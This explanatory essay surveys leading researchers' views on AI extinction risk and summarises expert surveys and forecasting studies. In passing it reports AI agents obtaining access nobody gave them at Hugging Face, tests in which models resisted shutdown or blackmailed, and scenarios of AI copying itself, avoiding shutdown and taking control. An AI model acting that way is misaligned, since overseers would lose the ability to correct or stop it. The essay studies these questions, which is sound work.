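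Long before ChatGPT, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, expected human-level AI fairly soon. In a 2011 Q&A on LessWrong, he gave it a 50% chance by 2028. He called AI his number one risk for the century, and said nobody had a good estimate of the chance that it would lead to extinction, which might be 5% or 50%. In December 2025 he still gave a 50% chance of "minimal" AGI by 2028, meaning AI that can do the mental tasks people typically can.

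Legg's predicted date was 17 years away when he said this, and Russell's was 80 years away, but both were worried. They agreed that a superintelligent machine with the wrong goals would be very hard to stop. Like Hinton, they reached that view without relying on evidence from chatbots.

### Doubts about language models

Gary Marcus shares LeCun's doubts about language models but not his opposition to strict regulation. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026), published in November, he still says that they are unreliable. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) also doubts that machines will try to take over the world any time soon, though he presumes they will eventually be superintelligent. Like LeCun and Ng, he thinks the warnings have made the leading companies richer.

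But Marcus wants much stricter rules than LeCun. He signed the 2023 pause letter and asked the Senate that year for a federal AI agency. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligence. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposes a permanent ban but says a temporary pause might be necessary, perhaps for years. He would rather let companies build more capable and autonomous systems only after they show an independent authority, "with high assurance," that they can control them. Tegmark proposed a similar burden of proof for developers in 2023.

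These opinions are consistent, because an unreliable system is less likely to outwit humanity but more likely to cause accidents when careless people rely on it. Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, reports that Marcus expects AI to cost lives and considers self-regulation insufficient. LeCun's low opinion of language models therefore can't fully explain his opposition to restrictions. Much of that opposition must come from his trust in engineers and his fear of concentrated power.

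Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, is harder to place. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that language models only imitate people and have no real goals, because predicting the next word doesn't change anything in the world. By 2026 he had co-founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence.

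Sutton nonetheless expects AI to succeed humanity as the leading form of intelligence. He gives the argument in Patel's *Richard Sutton*:

1. No single authority speaks for humanity and can decide how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

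Russell would accept most of this. He asks how people could "retain power forever over entities more powerful than human beings," and finds no good answer. But Sutton thinks people can choose to regard such machines as their offspring and be proud of them. In a 2023 talk, he said people should embrace and prepare for succession instead of resisting it. He wants the change to be voluntary, but his argument includes no reason to think people would have a choice.

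Sutton in effect predicts that humans will permanently lose control, but he doesn't think this would be a disaster. So even if everyone agreed on the probabilities, some people would be alarmed and others wouldn't, depending on what they would mind losing. But this difference in values can't explain why Hinton and LeCun disagree, because LeCun both expects and wants AI to stay submissive.

Sutton claims that language models have no goals, which *On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast with Richard Sutton*, a reply on LessWrong, calls absurd. Even if he is right, that doesn't make his own plans any safer. The agents he wants to build would learn by pursuing rewards, so the argument about instrumental goals would apply to them more directly than to a chatbot.

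Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, also thinks that scaling up present methods won't be enough, but he takes the danger seriously. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports his view that the "age of scaling" ended around 2025 and that AI needs new research ideas. He said models generalize much worse than people do, and estimated that a system that learns as well as a person is 5 to 20 years away. He wants to build AI that cares about all sentient life, and hopes for some limit on the power of the strongest systems. His technical criticism resembles LeCun's, but his plan for safety is closer to Hinton's.

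### Researchers who put other harms first

Melanie Mitchell, LeCun's partner in the Munk Debate, disputes the danger from AI's goals for a different reason. In a 2019 article in The New York Times, she argued that intelligence can't be separated from common sense and values as neatly as Russell's examples require. In her view, a machine clever enough to solve climate change would also have to understand why killing everyone was not a solution.

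The objection works well against the worry that machines will take requests too literally, but it is weaker against the worry that an AI will act like Bengio's con artist, who understands what his victims want and cheats them anyway.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in 2014 that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI in the next few hundred years. In 2018 he predicted that he wouldn't live to see a robot understand people as well as a six-year-old does. His current warnings concern physical machines. In a September 2025 essay, he advised people to stay at least three meters from a full-size walking robot, because it could injure them if it fell. He also thinks that when a person does one task well, it is reasonable to infer that they will do others well, but that people who judge machines this way tend to overestimate them. Hinton's reaction to a model explaining a joke may be an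 example, but the evidence from mathematics in 2026 no longer depends on impressions from a few conversations.

Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who created the image collection that helped start the deep-learning boom, told The Guardian in 2023 that she was more concerned about risks "here and now." In November 2025 she called language models "wordsmiths in the dark" because they lack experience of physical space. She opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, but the following year she co-led a report for the state's governor that recommended transparency rules and outside testing. The report also advised lawmakers to consider dangers that nobody had yet observed, noting that people can predict the harm from a nuclear weapon without seeing one explode. Li can therefore put present harms first and still accept moderate precaution.

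*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, defends this outlook more fully. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without being a separate species. They expect organizations to test AI on minor decisions before trusting it with major ones, so a system that badly misinterpreted its goals would fail before it had much power. This is a good reason to doubt that an untested machine will soon run an army, but it applies less to a system that obtains access nobody gave it, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

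People can worry about extinction without worrying less about present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in 2025 in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and disinformation. Governments still have to decide where to spend their money, however, so public concern is only part of the issue.

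### Builders who take the risk seriously

Legg, Sutskever and Demis Hassabis all signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, even though they had helped build the most capable models and so had a business interest in dismissing the risk. Hassabis said in July 2025 that the risk was "definitely non-zero" and probably not negligible, but declined to give a number. Goertzel (2026) writes in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* that Hassabis endorsed Amodei's September 2026 call for a slower pace more cautiously than Altman and Musk did.

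Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said in October 2025 that superintelligence might be less than a decade away. In Infostart's *Egy lemondás, amely megrázhatja az MI-piacot* (2026), he urges "extreme caution." He says the results of large-scale training often surprise even the researchers, and that systems will become harder to understand and check as they surpass people. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that he also said Anthropic had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control.

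Russell has another reply to the suspicion that such warnings are marketing. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he points out that Altman was warning about extinction in 2015, before OpenAI existed, and that Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would take control, when there were no technology companies to profit from saying so. Turing is the better example, because Altman co-founded OpenAI later in 2015 and the warnings helped explain to recruits and donors why they should join or give. Legg already had a company in 2011, but he could hardly have been hoping for laws against freely downloadable language models, which didn't exist yet.

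Business interests may still influence what researchers believe, despite these examples. People who fear AI and build it anyway often say that a careful company should get there first, a belief that suits their careers very well. But having a career reason to keep building AI did not stop them from believing it is dangerous.

### Optimists about superintelligence

Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose group developed an important type of neural network in the 1990s, has long expected AI to become much smarter than people. He told The Guardian in 2023 that nobody could stop its progress and that people shouldn't fear it. He thinks the most advanced systems will be interested mainly in one another and will move into space, where most of the resources are.

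Even if he is right about where they will end up, they would have to start with Earth's resources. Russell's coffee robot isn't interested in people either, but it disables a person who gets in its way. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term AGI, also expects superintelligence and calls the thesis that it would kill everyone "extremely incorrect." Both skeptics believe in superhuman machines and still reject the alarm, so disbelief in superintelligence can't be the only source of skepticism.

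### China

The disagreement crosses national borders. Ya-Qin Zhang, who heads an AI institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, signed the same extinction statement as Hinton and Bengio. In 2024 he estimated that AGI was 15 to 20 years away. He was president of Baidu while Ng ran its AI research, yet the two came to opposite conclusions about extinction.

Andrew Yao, also of Tsinghua, won the Turing Award in 2000. He and Zhang were among the 22 experts who joined Hinton and Bengio on the 2023 paper on safety spending. In a statement they signed in Shanghai in July 2025, Yao and Hinton said that some AI systems already showed both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' control, and asked developers to provide assurances of safety before deployment. These examples make it hard to dismiss the fear as a product of Silicon Valley culture, though Chinese and Western researchers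 read the same papers and attend the same meetings.

### The beliefs side by side

Empty cells mean that the person hasn't clearly stated a view. Dates are for human-level AI unless the table gives another milestone.

| | Language models | Expected date | Risk from AI's goals | Ease of control | Precaution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell | One piece of the puzzle (2023) | 1 to 4 years | High, since AI would resist shutdown | Very hard | No release until developers demonstrate safety |
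| Legg | No fundamental obstacle (2023) | 50% by 2028 | Serious (2011) | Possible if AI can reason well about ethics (2023) | Signed the 2023 statement |
| Hassabis | Essential, but may need further breakthroughs | 2028 or 2029 | A main worry, along with misuse | Solvable with enough time and care | Cautiously supports a slower pace |
| Sutskever | Scaling alone isn't enough | 5 to 20 years | Serious | Hard, so he wants AI that cares | Limits on the most powerful systems, gradual release |
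| Pachocki | | Superintelligence possibly within a decade (2025) | | Harder as systems surpass people | "Extreme caution" |
| Marcus | Unreliable | Superintelligence eventually | Low for now | Companies do it badly (2025) | Strong regulation, perhaps a temporary pause |
| Sutton | About a quarter of intelligence | Cites a median of 2040 | Expects AI to gain power | Not possible forever | Prepare for succession |
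| Mitchell | Doubts that they understand (2023) | | Low (2019) | | Against restrictions based on speculation (2023) |
| Brooks | People overestimate them | Not in his lifetime, for a robot with a six-year-old's understanding of people (2018) | Negligible for centuries (2014) | | |
| Li | Lack spatial experience | | | | Transparency, outside testing |
| Schmidhuber | | | Low, since AI will lose interest in people | | Against alarm (2023) |
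| Zhang | | 15 to 20 years (2024) | | | Signed the 2023 statement |
| Yao | | | Already visible in some systems | | Assurances before deployment |

Sutton gave the 2040 figure to reporters in Shanghai in July 2026, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. He called it the industry's median and said it could be 10 years too late or 20 years too early.

Researchers' opinions of language models are a poor guide to the last column. Marcus, Sutskever and Sutton all find the models inadequate, but Marcus wants strict regulation, Sutskever wants limits on the strongest systems, and Sutton wants people to prepare their AI successors. Views about goals and control are a better guide. Every researcher here who has clearly said that AI's own goals are a serious danger wants some form of precaution, though Marcus wants it for other reasons.

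### Who has moved

Several researchers who were already worried now expect the danger sooner. Russell's estimate has fallen from about 80 years to a few, and Hassabis moved his date earlier during 2026. In 2023, Paul Christiano gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he warned in September of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term."

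Sutskever, by contrast, moved his estimate later. In July 2023 he and a colleague wrote for OpenAI that superintelligence could arrive within the decade. In 2025 he gave a range of 5 to 20 years, or 2030 to 2045. He also became more favorable to releasing AI gradually, so that people can see what it does. He is still concerned enough about the danger to want a limit on how powerful the strongest systems become.

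Of the skeptics, Marcus came closest to converting. In May 2025 he considered extinction "vanishingly unlikely." Two months later, *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically* raised his estimate to "maybe 3%." Although Marcus often sounds more like Ng than Hinton, that estimate is 300,000 times Ng's figure for an AI takeover and only about three to seven times lower than Hinton's public estimate.

Marcus raised his estimate because he concluded that a powerful and reckless person might spread an AI that nobody could control, not because AI had become more intelligent. xAI had just released Grok 4, after an earlier version praised Hitler, and the company's founder, Elon Musk, had said he would like to be alive to see what AI did even if it turned out badly. Marcus rejects the idea that AI will cause extinction by 2030. That is compatible with a 3% risk over a longer period, but he may also have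 lowered his estimate since.

Meta, LeCun's former employer, has also changed its tone. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Alexandr Wang, the company's chief AI officer, warned that humanity may lose control of self-improving AI. Russell takes this as a sign that Meta now accepts the risk of extinction. But Zuckerberg suggested in September 2026 that the industry didn't need to slow down. Wang only joined Meta in 2025, so the change in tone came from a new hire, and LeCun has kept his opinion.

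Mitchell, Brooks and Schmidhuber have not announced a change of mind like Hinton's, and none of the worried researchers has said publicly that the danger was imaginary.

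## What surveys and structured studies of experts show

The few prominent researchers in the last section can't show which beliefs usually go together. Surveys can, at least roughly. The Forecasting Research Institute has also twice brought worried and unworried forecasters together to find out what they really disagree about.

### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace has led the largest survey of AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results of the 2023 survey, which 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues answered.

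Most respondents were sure of neither disaster nor safety. About 68% thought that good outcomes from very advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Of the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance of extremely good outcomes.

The answers depended on the wording. When Grace and her colleagues asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, the median answer was 5%. When they asked other respondents for the probability that this would happen because people couldn't control AI, the median was 10%. The second figure should be no higher than the first, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome. Perhaps naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine. Depending on the question, between 38%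 and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome that bad.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that asking for a probability of extinction already suggests that AI could cause it. Grace thinks misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust her method is. Asking the question this way may well raise the estimates, but it can't explain why people who read the same question gave such different answers.

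*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, offers a partial explanation for why experts' estimates differ. Suppose you know that one side of a die has a star and two sides don't, but you haven't seen the other three. 1/6 is a reasonable answer if someone asks how confident you are that a star will come up, but you might say 4/6 if they ask whether one could. Two experts could likewise agree about every known route to extinction and still give very different numbers, because one counts only those routes and the other allows for routes nobody has thought of.

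Grace's team surveyed researchers in the summer of 2022 and again in the autumn of 2023, which also allows a rough comparison of opinion before and after ChatGPT. In 2023, respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. But the median probability of an extremely bad outcome, assuming such machines would exist, was 5% both times. Medians often fall on round numbers, so this could hide a small change. Still, ChatGPT seems to have changed researchers' expectations about timing much more than their expectations about the outcome.

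### AI as a tool or an agent

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind such estimates. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. About 10% replied, and the 111 respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Six of them bear directly on the dispute:

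| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry | All who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 | 43% |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 | 35% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 | 42% |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 | 27% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 | 37% |
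| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 | 51% |

People who thought the risks were overstated also tended to think that future AIs would be tools without goals and that people could always turn them off. People who expected AIs to have drives for self-preservation tended to say that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Field calls the first view AI as a controllable tool and the second AI as an uncontrollable agent.

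Ng's comparison of AI to a hammer fits the first view, and Hinton's argument about subgoals fits the second. LeCun is harder to place, because he wants to build systems that pursue objectives but expects them to stay submissive.

These are clusters of beliefs, so they don't prove that the respondents fell into two camps. While 43% agreed that catastrophic risks were overstated, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The academics' averages were near 3, so many of them could also have held views in between.

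The safety researchers and the academics were 1.64 points apart on whether people can always turn AI off, but only 0.36 points apart on whether drives for self-preservation will emerge. This suggests that the groups disagree more about control than about goals. But the safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh (1.57 is 11/7 rounded, for example), so probably only seven of them answered. Seven people are too few to represent a whole profession, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship program that funded the survey.

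### Knowing the arguments

Omohundro and Bostrom's argument about instrumental goals is called instrumental convergence. Field found that 63% of respondents had at most heard of it, compared with 2% for logistic regression, a basic statistical method. 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well.

In Field's survey, the people who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried. For example, Field asked how well they knew the term "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising AI that becomes more capable than people. Of those who knew it well or fairly well, 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with this research than from disagreement with it.

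Experts who knew about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that the risks are overstated, but the link was weak. The correlation was −0.23, which means that about 5% of the variation in one answer goes along with variation in the other.

The survey also doesn't show whether reading about the danger makes people worry. Worried people read more about it, as Bengio did in 2023, and someone who takes a job in AI safety is likely to be worried already and will soon learn the vocabulary. People can also accept an argument without knowing its name. Half of the respondents expected drives for self-preservation to emerge, although most knew little or nothing about the term for this idea.

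Field also ran a randomized experiment, which can separate cause from effect. Respondents read one of four short passages, chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. Three were warnings, one each by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a WIRED article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people completed this part, about 22 per passage, so the experiment would probably have detected only a large effect. Each passage also took less than five minutes to read, so the experiment is a poor test of how knowing a subject well affects opinions.

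### The persuasion tournament

From June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters estimated various risks to humanity. Participants had months to change their minds and incentives to share their best arguments. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

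In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that neither side changed the other's views much in four months of discussion. They write that this would be puzzling if the participants had been careful Bayesians, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their beliefs when nobody can soon prove them wrong. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were.

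That is some evidence of bias among the worried participants. But the lack of change in participants' views is less puzzling than Karger and colleagues suggest, because the two sides may have read the same evidence differently, like the invented researchers A and B. The tournament supplied mostly arguments, which can't settle such a disagreement unless one side changes how it reads the evidence.

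Critics offered the simpler explanation that the participants had dozens of other questions to answer and that some of the supposed experts may have known little about the case for AI risk.

### The adversarial collaboration

The institute tested that explanation in April and May 2023 through an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

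The researchers chose 11 skeptical participants from the tournament who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% and explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters. The researchers also recruited 11 concerned participants, whom they expected to put the risk above 10%, through Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, and through others who worked on AI risk. Over eight weeks, the median skeptical participant spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, argued online and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarize the other's views.

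The skeptical group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because governments and the public had begun to respond to AI risk, not because of anything the skeptics had said.

Both groups could summarize the other's best arguments well, and 80 hours of hearing the case for concern barely moved the skeptics. This counts against the idea that skeptics just haven't heard that case. However, the skeptics in the study had still given low estimates at the end of the tournament, so anyone the arguments easily persuaded would not have qualified.

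Beliefs also often change little in adversarial collaborations. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated.

The two groups disagreed far more about some routes to extinction than others:

| How AI causes extinction by 2100 | Concerned median | Skeptical median | Ratio |
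|---|---|---|---|
| AI does it intentionally | 12% | 0.02% | 600 |
| AI does it unintentionally | 3% | 0.01% | 300 |
| People use AI to do it | 0.5% | 0.03% | 17 |

The skeptical and concerned groups were closest on deliberate misuse, a risk that doesn't depend on AI having dangerous goals of its own. They also agreed that AI would probably exceed people at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100, with the skeptical group giving this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%.

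But the two groups disagreed by centuries about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the skeptical group's was 2450. The skeptics argued that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind, and that companies and governments might not use powerful AI widely. The groups gave similar chances that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives much worse within the next thousand years. The concerned group put the chance at 40% and the skeptical group at 30%.

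### The best crux

The participants and organizers came up with about 250 possible cruxes that time would settle, mostly by 2030, and collected forecasts on the most promising. The best one was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with two participants they call Blake and Yael:

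| | Estimate of catastrophe | If testers find these abilities | If they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (skeptical) | 0.2% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

Blake thought there was a 15% chance that testers would find these abilities, and Yael thought 31.5%. Rosenberg and colleagues combined these into a chance of about 22%, which makes the expected gap

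$$0.22 \times 30.3 + 0.78 \times 19.2 \approx 21.6$$

The expected gap is about one percentage point smaller than before, a reduction of 5%. Finding the dangerous abilities would widen the gap between Blake and Yael. The expected gap shrinks only because Yael would worry less if years passed without anyone finding them.

Blake was unusually unmoved. The median skeptical participant would have raised their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1% if testers had found that models could copy themselves and survive attempts to shut them down, but thought there was only a 1% chance of testers finding this. The attack on Hugging Face was alarming, but models can break out of a test without having these abilities.

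The two groups also disagreed about whose judgment counted as evidence and, in Elga's terms, didn't treat each other as peers. The skeptical group would have learned more from superforecasters becoming worried than from any other result by 2030. If leading safety researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the concerned group would become much less worried, but seven of the nine skeptical participants who considered this wouldn't change their estimates at all.

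Much of the disagreement was also about which side had to prove its case. The skeptical participants thought many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, as Ng did in his Senate statement, while the concerned participants thought survival would require many things to go right. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the skeptical group wanted real demonstrations.

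### The 2026 panel and the limits of the evidence

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of experts and superforecasters. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked them how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%.

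In 2022 the superforecasters had been much less worried than the experts about extinction, but here they gave the higher number. People can therefore expect AI to do serious harm and still think extinction very unlikely. LeCun and Ng are not unusual in accepting that AI can do harm while giving low estimates of extinction.

The studies agree most on the importance of control. In Field's survey, concern about AI was correlated with views on whether people can keep control of it. In the adversarial collaboration, the skeptical and concerned groups disagreed most about extinction that AI causes by itself, and hardly at all about the arrival of powerful AI. Timing may matter more in the wider field than among the four famous researchers, though, since 42% of Field's respondents thought AGI was too far away to worry about.

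All of these results depend on who answered. About nine in ten of the people Field contacted didn't respond, and Rosenberg and colleagues picked their 22 participants because they disagreed. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100. People who think the subject is silly are probably less likely to fill in a long questionnaire about it, and people who worry about AI organized or paid for much of this research.

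The answers also go out of date quickly. In the 2022 tournament, the experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2035. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The experts were closer, but that is only weak evidence that they are right about extinction. The adversarial collaboration and Field's survey came before the 2025 blackmail and shutdown tests, and even the 2026 panel finished a month before the attack on Hugging Face. The skeptical participants had said that demonstrations would sway them more than theory, so their 2023 estimates may no longer reflect their views.
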